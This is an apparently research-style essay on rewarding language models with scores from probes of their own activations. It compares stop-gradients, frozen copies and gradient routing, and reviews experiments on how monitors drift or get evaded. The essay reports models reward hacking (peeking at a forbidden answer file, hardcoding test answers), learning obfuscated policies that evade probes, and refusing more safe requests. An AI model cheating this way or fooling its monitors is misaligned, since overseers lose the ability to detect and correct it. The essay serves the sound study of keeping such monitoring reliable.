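Fel and colleagues also tested a case that contains both terms. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on number puzzles in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file containing the target number. They subtracted an internal score for this cheating from the task reward. One version of the training let gradients flow through the live policy's score, and another blocked them.

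The gradient can also pass through a world model. DreamerV2 can send the gradient of a predicted return back through its imagined states to the actions that led to them. Hafner and colleagues found that this gradient worked substantially better than the policy-gradient term for controlling simulated robots, but substantially worse on Atari games. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) also trains its policy with gradients that pass through the world model's transitions.

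Sampling an action normally interrupts such a gradient. DreamerV2 gets around this with a *straight-through* estimate, which replaces the sampled action with

sample + probabilities − stopgrad(probabilities)

If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and the agent samples the first action, the value of this expression is (1, 0), but its gradient is the gradient of the probabilities. Here the stop-gradient helps gradients pass through the sampling step, which would otherwise block them.

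DreamerV2 keeps its world model fixed while the policy learns. The gradient passes through the predicted return but can change only the actions, not the return predicted for a given sequence of actions. Gradients through a score can therefore damage it only if they update the weights that produce the scored activations.

| Training setup | Policy-gradient term | Gradient through the score | Can the score of a fixed output change? |
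|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a reward read from the live policy | Yes | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| The attached version of Fel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly |
| The hinge of Libon and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, directly |
| DreamerV2 on Atari games | Yes | No | Not while the policy learns |
| DreamerV2 on simulated robots | No | Yes, into the actions | Not while the policy learns |

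This safeguard depends on keeping the policy's weights separate from the weights that compute the reward. A later agent, Dreamer 4, shares more weights between the two. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning the policy and the reward model into the same transformer that serves as the world model, then training the policy on imagined events. In such a network, the safeguard depends on which weights that last stage may update.

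### What the policy-gradient argument establishes

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that ordinary reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on a model to fool a probe with its activations, because the gradient does not pass through the probe. A probe penalty changes the advantage of each sampled answer, and the gradient then flows through the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens. The penalty can make an answer less likely, but it does not train the model to write the same answer with different activations.

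The argument is sound for a single update because fixing the weights and the text also fixes the activations, apart from random noise inside the network. The policy never samples two versions of the same text with different activations, so the reward cannot reinforce one over the other.

However, "the same text" has to include everything the model has written so far. A model that reasons before it answers can write different reasoning before the same final sentence, and the activations at that sentence will differ. Suppose the shop's model writes "The listing is technically unclear" in its notes before telling the customer that the laptop is new. If the false answer then gets a higher honesty score, a detached reward will make those notes more likely. Taufeeque and colleagues call a policy that evades a probe through its text an "obfuscated policy", and their proof does not rule out such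 a policy.

Nor does the proof say that activations stay the same from one update to the next. Let g be the detached gradient and η the learning rate. After one step, the score of any fixed answer y′ changes by approximately

η g · ∇r_θ(x, y′)

The stop-gradient removes the direct term from g, but it doesn't make g perpendicular to ∇r. The score of y′ can drift whenever the weights that make an answer more likely also affect how the network represents y′. Taufeeque and colleagues observed such drift even in training without a probe penalty, so it does not require pressure from the reader.

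The drift affects what the policy learns even though no gradient passes through the reader, because the reader computes the next batch's rewards from the changed activations. If it now gives a false answer a higher score, that answer's advantage rises too, and the policy may produce it more often.

The argument is also limited to policy-gradient methods with numerical rewards, which excludes a probe loss like the one Libon and colleagues used. It concerns the direction of the pressure rather than its eventual effect, so only experiments can determine how accurate the reader remains.

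### An example with a shared weight

A policy with one weight t is enough to show the difference between detaching a score and freezing the network behind it. Suppose the shop's model has only two answers, an honest one and a false one. The probability of the honest answer is

p = sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The honest answer always scores 1, while the false answer scores 0.5t because the weight that makes honesty more likely also affects how the network represents the false answer. Training starts at t = 0, where each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the reader correctly scores the honest answer 1 and the false answer 0.

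The average score is

J = p + (1 − p) × 0.5t

and its gradient is

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5t) + 0.5(1 − p)

The first part is the policy-gradient term, which is proportional to the gap between the two scores. The second is the direct term, which raises the false answer's score in proportion to how often the model gives that answer.

| t | Probability of the honest answer | Score of the honest answer | Score of the false answer | Policy-gradient term | Direct term |
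|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.52 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Detached training uses only the policy-gradient term. As t rises, the model gives the false answer less often, but that answer's score rises. At t = 2, both answers score 1 and learning stops, with the model still giving the false answer 12% of the time. This harmful saturation occurs without any gradient through the reader.

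Attached training continues past this point because the direct term is still positive. Above t = 2, the false answer scores higher than the honest one and the policy-gradient term turns negative. The two terms cancel when t = 3 + e⁻ᵗ, or about 3.05. The average score there is 1.02, compared with 1 where detached training stopped.

In this example, attached training produced more honest answers, 95% against 88%. But its reader now ranks the false answer above the honest one every time, so a developer who used the score to monitor for lies would flag the honest answers. The model's honesty and the reader's accuracy need separate measurements, because neither can be inferred from the other.

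If a frozen copy made at t = 0 does the scoring, the false answer always scores 0 and the gap stays at 1. The policy-gradient term is p(1 − p), which never reaches zero, so the probability of the honest answer keeps approaching 1, ever more slowly. A slow copy would eventually catch up with t, so it would only delay the stop at t = 2. Detaching holds each score constant only within an update, while a frozen copy gives a text the same score throughout training.

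The details of the training method change how the policy reaches t = 2, but they don't change the problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When only two scores are possible, this division cancels the size of the gap between them, so the updates would not shrink as the scores converged. The policy would reach t = 2 sooner and then move back and forth around it. A KL penalty would stop t at a lower value, which would limit the drift but also leave the model less honest.

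The direction of the drift in this example is an assumption. If the false answer scored −0.5t instead, detached training would widen the gap from 1, and the reader would become more discriminating as the policy improved. Nothing in the detached update favours either direction. In a large network, different answers may drift in different directions at the same time.

### Separating beliefs from desires

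The reader failed in the example because the policy used the same weight to choose an answer and to represent it. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes argues that the brain avoids the most obvious form of this problem by learning beliefs (what it expects) separately from desires (what it wants). In his simplified model, desires are a learned linear function of beliefs that scores how good each thought or plan is.

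The separation depends on prediction errors changing beliefs while rewards change desires. An interpretability system can read the beliefs to set the reward, but the reward does not directly change those beliefs. Byrnes concludes that the system therefore creates no gradient that directly undermines its accuracy.

Let the weights θ_B determine the activations that the reader scores, and let the weights θ_D determine how the policy acts on them. Reward training updates only θ_D. Because the score does not depend on θ_D, both the direct term and the drift that remained after detaching disappear. If the shop's example had one weight for choosing answers and another for representing them, reward training would raise the first and leave the second at zero. The gap would stay at 1, as it did with the frozen copy.

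Unlike a frozen copy, the beliefs can keep learning from new observations. This is useful if the world changes, but it also lets the policy influence the beliefs indirectly, because its actions determine what the system observes and those observations train the beliefs. Byrnes acknowledges that such indirect routes can cause problems. He thinks they already do in people, whose social instincts are less reliably kind than they might seem in theory.

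On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction to his claim that the loop does not close. He imagines a deception probe connected to the reward, and two deceptive plans that already exist among the system's beliefs, of which only plan A triggers the probe. Predictive learning would neither create plan B nor push the system towards it. But if the system happens to carry out plan B, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. A plan partway between the two could earn a partial reward, which would let the system approach plan B step by step.

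The correction describes how the policy-gradient term acts on behaviour that a fixed reader misses. In the shop, plan A might be a blunt lie and plan B a lie phrased to resemble the honest examples. Keeping beliefs and desires apart prevents the reward from reshaping how either plan is represented, but the policy can still choose the plan that scores better. Byrnes still considers the separated design much less obviously doomed, because the reward cannot directly rewrite what the system has learned about the world.

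He does not extend this defence to language models as developers now train them. He calls straightforward training of this kind "almost definitely a very bad idea" for these models unless interpretability tools become good enough to withstand optimization against them. Language models have no obvious boundary at which to make the separation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that a language model's policy and world model are the same model. DreamerV2 is much closer to the design Byrnes describes. Its 20-million-parameter world model learns by prediction, while a separate 1-million-parameter policy network learns from predicted returns.

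### Routing the reward around the reader

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested building the separation with *gradient routing*, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes as a way to control what a network learns from particular data, and where. During training, a mask m decides how much of the gradient passes through a given point in the network. The operation can be written as

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stopgrad(a)

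The output equals a for any value of m, so the mask does not affect what the network computes. With m = 1 the whole gradient passes, with m = 0 none does, and with m = 0.3 the layers below receive 30% of it. The mask can differ from one example to the next, so ordinary text could train the whole network while rewarded answers train only part of it.

The suggestion was to apply updates from an interpretability-based reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter was unsure whether such parameters exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to build in the separation from the start of training, or they might find suitable parameters afterwards. Even then, optimization might indirectly defeat the interpretability tool.

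A cruder arrangement does not require locating desires. The developer could place a mask with m = 0 at the reader's layer whenever the model trains on rewarded answers, so that the reward updates only the layers above the reader. A given text would then always produce the same activation at the reader's layer and so the same score, as with a frozen copy, but without a second network. This holds only if nothing else trains the lower layers and the model's output layer does not share weights with its input layer, as it does in some language models.

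The drawback is that the policy can learn only in its upper layers, which may not be enough if the behaviour depends on computations lower down. There is also no guarantee that beliefs sit below the reader and desires above it. The upper layers could learn not to use the honesty information that the reader measures. The reader would then still accurately measure what the lower layers represent, but the model's answers would depend on something else. As with plan B, the developer would have to check the answers directly.

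### Reading a baseline instead of a reward

Another way to remove the incentive to change the score is to keep the reward outside the network and read only a *baseline* from the activations. A baseline estimates how much reward the policy can expect on a prompt. To make the gradient less noisy, training subtracts the baseline from the actual reward, so an answer counts as good only if it does better than expected.

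*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) introduces POISE, a self-read design in which the reward itself does not come from the network. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A linear probe predicts the average reward for the prompt from the policy's uncertainty about each token and its hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning.

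Subtracting a baseline b leaves the expected gradient unchanged if b does not depend on the sampled answer:

E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇(1) = 0

The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a baseline may depend on anything that the sampled quantity does not influence. Hidden states from the prompt alone would satisfy this condition, but those from the reasoning do not, because they belong to the answer whose reward the baseline adjusts.

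Suppose the policy gives a correct answer with probability p = sigmoid(t), and the probe predicts 0.8 from a correct answer's activations and 0.3 from a wrong one's. The true gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p). If each answer uses its own prediction as the baseline, the expected update is

p(1 − p)[(1 − 0.8) − (0 − 0.3)] = 0.5p(1 − p)

which is half of what it should be. A probe that predicted every reward perfectly would reduce the update to zero. In general, a baseline read from the answer's own activations acts as a self-read reward with its sign reversed, so the policy learns partly to avoid answers whose activations look successful.

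Choi and colleagues avoid this by sampling two independent answers to each prompt and computing each answer's baseline from the other's activations. In the example, the average baseline is now the same for correct and wrong answers, so it cancels and the expected update is p(1 − p) again. The probe could also leak information because it learns from the same rewards, so POISE computes the baselines before it updates the probe on the current batch.

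GRPO's group mean does not quite meet the same condition, because it includes the reward of the answer being judged. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected gradient, without changing its direction. With four answers per group, the expected gradient is three quarters of the true one. POISE avoids this problem, but its proof covers the plain policy gradient, and the method also limits how far each update can change the probabilities, which can introduce bias.

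An accurate baseline from only two answers makes room for more prompts. If a batch contains B answers, with m answers to each prompt, the variance of the gradient is

(1/B) × variance within prompts + (m/B) × variance between prompts

With the batch size fixed, the second part is four times as large with eight answers per prompt as with two. Choi and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, on tasks from six areas, including mathematics and code. They report that, with the same amount of computing, POISE outperformed DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO that they ran with eight answers per prompt.

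A stop-gradient is appropriate for the baseline in POISE because the expected reward does not depend on the baseline, so a gradient through it would add an incorrect term. That reason does not apply to a self-read reward, where the score is the objective and detaching it removes a real part of the gradient.

If the shop's honesty score drifts, the developer rewards the wrong answers, whereas drift in the POISE probe makes the updates noisier but leaves their average direction correct. The probe also keeps learning from fresh outside rewards, and the policy gains nothing, on average, by changing the activations that the probe reads. But POISE needs a program that can check every answer, so it cannot replace a self-read reward for a goal such as honesty, which no available program can check.

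## Does blocking the gradient keep the reader accurate in practice?

According to the policy-gradient argument, a detached reward should not directly train a model to disguise its activations, but the activations may drift anyway. Experiments support both predictions. Over short training runs, the original reader stays considerably more accurate if gradients cannot pass through it, though it often gets somewhat worse. The size of the drop depends heavily on the task, and in one coding experiment readers failed under ordinary reinforcement learning even though the reward did not use a reader.

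The most direct comparisons come from Fel and colleagues at Goodfire. The company markets Silico, a platform for training models, and has used it to demonstrate rewards read from probes. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of training is safe, so results from other groups are more valuable.

### Cheating at a number puzzle

The number puzzles that Fel and colleagues used to train Qwen3.5-9B are a version of the game Countdown. The model opens a file with a few numbers and has to combine them using arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target, while the forbidden file contains the exact target. For example, with the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and an interval from 31 to 40, the solution might be 4 × 7 + 3 = 31.

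A correct solution on attempt n earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. Failure earns nothing. Knowing the target saves attempts, so a model can earn more by peeking at the forbidden file. It can also exploit a loophole without peeking, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. Any solution reached without peeking counts as honest, even if the model has learned this pattern.

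To discourage peeking, Fel and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on a reader at layer 19. The reader was either a logistic probe, fitted to the untrained model's activations at the points where it made forbidden or permitted tool calls, or a difference of means between correct and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. Each episode's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, and the penalty was at most 0.4 reward points for each standard deviation by which that score exceeded the average of its group of 32 episodes.

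They compared three arms, computing the score on the live policy with a detached reward, on the live policy with gradients flowing through the score, and on a separate model that never changed. They describe the third model as a frozen copy, but it was Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model with its own reader, and not a copy of the policy before training. Strictly speaking, this arm therefore did not use a self-read reward.

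All three real penalties nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. With ordinary GRPO, the share of episodes with peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty along a random direction made no difference, so arbitrarily disturbing the reward was not enough. These figures are averages over three runs. Discarding every episode with peeking before each update worked in only one run out of three.

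Behaviour alone, then, gives a developer no reason to block the gradient. The difference appeared when Fel and colleagues tested the original probe on held-out episodes that the model had written before training. They ran these episodes through each trained network and checked whether the probe still separated forbidden calls from permitted ones. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of forbidden calls that the probe flags and the share of permitted calls that it lets through. A probe that guesses at random or flags nothing scores 0.5.

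Before training, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.98. After 150 updates with an attached reward it was 0.57, close to chance. In the other variants it was between 0.87 and 0.90. A linear probe refitted to the trained network reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the network still distinguished the two kinds of call.

Balanced accuracy depends on the reader's threshold, so it can fall even when the reader still ranks every call correctly. Suppose two forbidden calls score 3 and 2, two permitted calls score −2 and −3, and the reader flags everything above 0. If training lowers all four scores by 4, the reader flags nothing and its balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.5. But the forbidden calls still score higher than the permitted ones, so the AUROC stays at 1 and a new threshold would restore the balanced accuracy. We can't tell from the Countdown figures whether the scores shifted in this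 way or the ranking got worse.

They do show that the reader's direction became outdated. With the attached reward, the refitted probe's direction was about 58 degrees from the original (a cosine of 0.53). In the other runs, the angle was between 41 and 49 degrees. Blocking the gradient reduced the movement but left most of it.

In the run scored by Qwen3.6-35B, the policy's own activations never entered the reward, yet its original reader also lost about a tenth of its accuracy. That loss must have been a side effect of other learning, as the drift argument predicts. The same side effect helps explain the accuracy lost without an attached gradient.

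All of these measurements use text that the model wrote before training, so they show how the new network represents old episodes. A reader could pass this test and still miss a newly learned kind of cheating. Using old text is reasonable, because a policy that has almost stopped peeking produces very few new examples of it, but the test measures changes in the activations and cannot detect evasion through the text.

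The effects on behaviour carried over to a different game. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles without further training, again with the solution in a forbidden file. Before the Countdown training, the model peeked in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99%. None of the models trained with an internal penalty peeked in more than 0.4%. Honest solving rose to between 48% and 60% with readers on the live policy, and to 71% with Qwen3.6-35B as the scoring model. It is unclear whether freezing caused the higher result, because the scoring model was also larger and had a different reader.

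### Harmful answers with the same probe in two roles

In a second set of experiments, Fel and colleagues dropped the task reward and trained only on the internal score and a KL penalty. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and an *abliterated* version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from which the direction in activation space responsible for refusals had been removed. Both models answered most harmful requests before training. The main runs lasted 50 updates, each using 32 harmful prompts.

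Some runs repeated the method of Libon and colleagues, in which the gradient of a hinge loss passes through the probe into the activations. Others used a detached reward that charged each token for the harm that followed it:

cost of token t = zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + …

Here zₜ is the harmfulness score of token t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later harm count for less. If three successive tokens score 0, 0 and 2 and γ is 0.5, their costs are 0.5, 1 and 2. Training makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to harm, even when the token itself is harmless.

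For each method, Fel and colleagues considered only versions of the model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on general tests and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal. From these, they selected the least harmful version, measuring harmfulness by the StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Original reader's AUROC |
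|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (before training) | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Probe loss, with gradients through the live policy's activations | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Detached reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None (before training) | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Probe loss, with gradients through the live policy's activations | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Detached reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

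In this experiment, the frozen copy was the policy from before training. The original reader stayed just as accurate, with an AUROC of 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama, when the detached reward was instead read from the live policy by a reader refitted after every update.

The lower harmfulness came with more refusals. On a separate set of safe XSTest prompts, not used to select the models, Mistral went from answering 91% to 67% with the frozen copy's reward, and Llama went from 89% to 81%. With the probe loss, Mistral answered 91% and Llama 86%. Mistral's 80% in the table is exactly the selection threshold. This may be partly an artefact of the selection, because if refusing more often lowers the harm score, choosing the least harmful eligible model tends to favour one that only just passes.

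The runs in the table also differ in several ways at once, since the reward used a difference of means and the loss used a fitted probe. Fel and colleagues therefore used the same probe in both roles for 50 updates. When gradients passed through it, the original reader's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they refitted the training probe during the run. When the probe supplied a detached reward instead, the original reader ended at 0.84 to 0.86. It ended at 0.87 in a run with no penalty for harm, so its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than in that run with the detached reward, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 lower with the probe loss.

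This comparison still swaps one gradient term for the other, because the probe loss has only the direct term and the detached reward has only the policy-gradient term. A further control adds only the direct term. It starts with a loss computed by a frozen copy, whose gradient reaches the policy through the policy's token probabilities. With that loss alone, the original reader had an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.84 on Llama. Adding the direct term, as a hinge loss on the policy's own activations, lowered the AUROC to 0.67 and 0.74. This is the closest counterpart to Chen and He's test of SimSiam with and without its stop-gradient, although the damage in their test was total rather than partial.

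Weakening the probe loss did not keep the original reader accurate. Fel and colleagues varied the loss's strength from 0.1 to 8 on Mistral and from 0.25 to 8 on Llama, and the reader ended between 0.52 and 0.74. When the rewards came from the frozen copy, it stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 at every strength they tried.

Each harmfulness configuration used a single random seed, so a difference such as 0.84 against 0.86 means little. The gap between about 0.6 and about 0.85 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is much larger and appears in both models and across a wide range of strengths. A reliable margin of error for its size would require repeated runs.

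### What the direct gradient does to the activations

Rotation of the network's representation of harm doesn't seem enough to explain why the original reader failed when gradients passed through the probe. The difference of means rotated by as much as 62 degrees on Mistral in that case, but it also rotated by about 50 degrees under the frozen copy's reward, where the original reader kept an AUROC of 0.84.

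A rotation doesn't necessarily ruin a reader. Suppose the average harmful and the average safe answer are 10 units apart, and the reader points along the line between them. If that line turns by 50 degrees, the averages are still 6.4 units apart in the reader's direction. If it turns by 62 degrees, they are 4.7 units apart. With bell-shaped scores of constant spread, an AUROC of 0.87 would fall to about 0.77 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. The measured AUROC was higher than this calculation predicts with the frozen copy's reward and lower with the probe loss, so something besides the angle must have changed, and a developer can't tell from the angle alone whether an old reader still works.

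Moving the old monitor to a different layer would not have helped either, because Fel and colleagues found that the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, even though the probe loss acted at layer 19. At update 50, linear probes refitted to the trained networks still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. More flexible readers raised this by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gain was about the same in networks trained without a harm penalty, so there was little sign that information about harm had moved into a nonlinear form.

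The direct gradient also made activations longer, because repeatedly pushing an activation against the reader's direction eventually lengthens it, whatever it contained before. Fel and colleagues had excluded from training any answer token whose activation at layer 19 was more than twice the base model's median length. Training through the probe eventually pushed tokens past this limit. The hinge loss no longer applied to those tokens, so a low training loss could mean that tokens had passed the limit. Under the frozen copy's reward, the lengths of Llama's activations stayed within 3% of their original values.

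Longer training widened the gap. With gradients through the probe, the original reader's AUROC on Mistral fell from about 0.6 at update 50 to 0.30 at update 400. Perhaps the ranking reversed because training used harmful prompts and the gradient shifted the scores of harmful text the most, until they passed those of safe text. With the frozen copy's reward, the original reader still had an AUROC of 0.85 at update 400, although the answers had degenerated by then.

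Those long runs compared the probe loss with a frozen copy. For a detached reward read from the live policy, the evidence covers only 150 updates on Countdown and 50 on harmfulness. This limit matters because drift can accumulate even without a gradient through the reader, as in the shared-weight example. Fel and colleagues warn that longer training can degrade the original reader even when the scoring model is frozen, and they leave open whether their results hold for the largest models.

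### Results from other groups

The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* all send gradients through the probe, so they can test only the half of the comparison where the gradient isn't blocked. They do show an early stage of the failure. With a fixed linear probe on Llama, the activations of both harmful and benign answers moved against the probe's direction within the first five updates. The two groups stayed apart, but the harmful one crossed the fixed threshold and the probe stopped flagging it. The numerical example above has the same kind of shift, which a new threshold would have corrected.

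That seems milder than the loss of ranking that Fel and colleagues measured with AUROC after 50 updates. Both results could be right if activations first move together and only later lose their order along the old direction. Libon and colleagues also found that, after training against a fixed probe, new linear probes recovered the concept about as well as before training, with AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama.

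Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B both with and without gradients passing through a probe. Gemma-3-1B is a small language model, and the version they used had received no safety training. In the first method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they used the probe to pick the least and the most toxic reply. They then trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. No gradient could pass through the probe because it had scored the replies before training began. In the second method, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments and included the probe's toxicity estimate in the loss, with gradients flowing through it.

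| Training | Use of the probe | AUROC of the training probes afterwards | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO) | One probe labels the pairs | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Ten probes label the pairs | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Imitation of toxic comments | None | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Imitation of toxic comments | One probe in the loss | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Imitation of toxic comments | Ten probes in the loss, used in turn | 0.958 | 0.957 |

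The training probes lost accuracy when gradients passed through them, which agrees with Fel and colleagues, but the drop was much smaller than theirs, at 0.016 to 0.032 relative to imitation without a probe. Wehner and Fritz think this is because the scores mostly moved down together and kept their order. The probe may also have exerted little pressure, since 35% of the replies were still toxic after training with it, compared with 38% without it.

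The two routes also differ in training data and main objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient path. Each result comes from one run, and Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy. They counted toxic replies on 100 prompts, so one percentage point is a single reply.

Wehner and Fritz's most surprising result comes from a run in which a separate text classifier chose the DPO pairs and no probe influenced training. Probes that had been accurate before training fell to an AUROC of 0.866, and newly fitted ones reached only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's labels favors keeping the features the probe measures, while training on an outside classifier's labels does not, but a single noisy run is weak support for that explanation.

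Gradients into the activations don't always damage a reader. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell landbirds from waterbirds on photographs in which the background always matched the class. They penalized the classifier for relying on the background. One penalty was the square of g, which measures how strongly the class score responds to the background direction. Another was the square of g × a, where a is the amount of background in the activation. This second penalty can also reach zero if the network stops representing the background.

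When the penalties acted on the last layer, the original background reader's AUROC stayed near 1.0 under the first penalty but fell towards chance under the product. A stop-gradient on *a* would remove the incentive to shrink *a* and leave only the incentive to reduce *g*. But when the penalties acted on a middle layer, the reader's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above even under the product. When Fel and colleagues trained a language model to be less sycophantic, the product penalty lowered the original reader's AUROC only from 0.981 to 0.931. How much a gradient damages the reader depends on the objective and the layer, and harmfulness training against a hinge may be close to a worst case.

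### Drift with no reader in the reward

The drift that Taufeeque and colleagues observed without a probe penalty arose in a coding task, where a language model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would score it. Because of a penalty on length, the model earned the most reward by hardcoding, which means writing out the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

Before training, general deception probes fitted on examples from other domains separated hardcoded from honest solutions with an AUROC of about 0.99. After the models learned to hardcode, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66. A stop-gradient could not have prevented this drop, because the reward contained no probe. Adding a probe penalty did not cause more drift than ordinary reinforcement learning.

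Despite the reassuring results with refitted readers, refitting does not always restore accuracy. Deception probes that Taufeeque and colleagues fitted after training, again on examples from other domains, failed as well. A new probe fitted on hardcoded and honest solutions from the coding task itself had an AUROC of 1.00. A developer can therefore recover such a reader only with labelled examples of the specific misbehaviour. Fel and colleagues had such examples for both of their tasks, but the developer of a general honesty reader may not know which new kind of dishonesty to collect examples of.

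Such failures make it unclear what the reader should measure. After training, the models endorsed hardcoding as acceptable in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. If a model no longer treats hardcoding as deceptive, a low deception score may accurately reflect its changed judgement, even though the developer still considers the behaviour dishonest. In the shop example, a model might come to treat a thoroughly repaired laptop as new. It would then score as honest when it told the customer the laptop was new, because the reader would be measuring sincerity when the developer wanted to measure accuracy.

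The drift was also much larger than in the harmfulness experiments, where the original reader lost no more than 0.03 when the same probe was used detached. This may be because the deception probes had to generalize from other domains, whereas the harmfulness reader was tested on data similar to its training data. It may also be because the coding reward taught the models to do what the probes were supposed to detect, while the harmfulness reward discouraged the behaviour its reader detected. If the second difference matters, a reader is most likely to lose accuracy when the task reward encourages the behaviour and the internal penalty is too weak to outweigh it.

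Gupta and Jenner (2025) report in *RL-Obfuscation* that language models can learn to evade some monitors of their activations during reinforcement learning.

An imperfect reader can still be useful as a reward. Wong, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steering RL Training* with a model that solved programming problems and had access to the function that evaluated its solutions. A penalty based on a probe eliminated cheating in every run, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. The probe did better than a ground-truth monitor whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 90%. They suspect the probe also reacted to early signs of cheating, before the model had cheated. If so, some of the probe's apparent errors may have helped training, and accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between readers. In a minority of runs, however, they saw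 signs that the model was evading the probe.

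## What does a frozen reader protect, and what does it leave open?

A stop-gradient holds a score constant within one update, but the activations behind the score can still drift between updates. Freezing stops that drift if it covers all the weights that produce the score. Even then, freezing protects only the score of a given text. The policy can still learn to write different texts, which is how the longest training runs failed.

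### Three things to freeze

A linear reader's score, w · h + b, depends on the probe's weights and on the activation h, which in turn depends on the text and on every layer below the reader. Freezing only the probe adds no overhead and fixes w and b, but training the layers below can still change h, so the score of a fixed text can change too.

A developer can also freeze every layer up to the reader, which has much the same effect as blocking the reward's gradient there with a mask. A given text still gets the same score and the reward still comes from the policy itself, but only the layers above the reader can be trained. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so a reader at layer 19 would leave 13 to train.

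Results from Fel and colleagues give mixed hints about how much this would hurt. In their harmfulness runs, the direction that represents harm rotated mostly near and above layer 19 and moved little below about layer 12, so freezing the lowest layers might hurt little. But when they trained a model to be less sycophantic, the weights changed most in the few layers just below the one where the penalty acted. Copying the weights of only five layers into an ordinarily trained model carried over much of the effect. This design would freeze those layers. Neither experiment tested this design, and the sycophancy penalty sent its gradient directly into the layers below it, which may explain why the changes were concentrated there.

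The remaining option is to freeze a copy of the whole network and use it to score the policy's text. Every layer of the policy can then learn, while a given text keeps the same score throughout training. This requires memory for a second network and a second pass over every answer, but the extra memory and compute can be small. A KL penalty already needs the original model's probabilities for each answer, and the same pass produces the activations used for scoring. Fel and colleagues trained their harmfulness models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights untouched and trains small matrices added to them, so switching off those matrices recovers the frozen copy without storing a second network.

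| What the developer freezes | Score of a fixed text | What can still change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | Can drift | All the activations, and the texts | None |
| The probe and every layer up to it | Constant | The layers above the reader, and the texts | Less of the network can learn |
| The probe and a whole copy of the network | Constant | The whole policy, and the texts | A second pass over each answer, and sometimes a second network in memory |

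A frozen copy always gives the same answer the same score, which makes the average reward easier to interpret. If its average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the same prompts, the policy must be writing different answers. When the live policy scores its own answers, the same rise could happen because its activations changed while its answers stayed the same.

The guarantee does not cover using the reader to monitor the policy, because the reader is then applied to the policy's changed activations, whichever network supplied the reward. When the frozen copy supplied the reward, the original readers' AUROC on Llama stayed within 0.03 of its value in a run without a harm penalty, at every layer. On Mistral, AUROC fell more in the final layers.

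### Rewarding a model for repairing its hallucinations

The most detailed use of a frozen copy is an experiment Prasad and colleagues published in February 2026. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers and to repair the ones it did make.

The probes first needed labelled claims, so Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then decided whether to keep each unsupported claim, correct it by supplying the right fact, or retract it by admitting that it might be wrong. Gemini judged 15% of the corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions.

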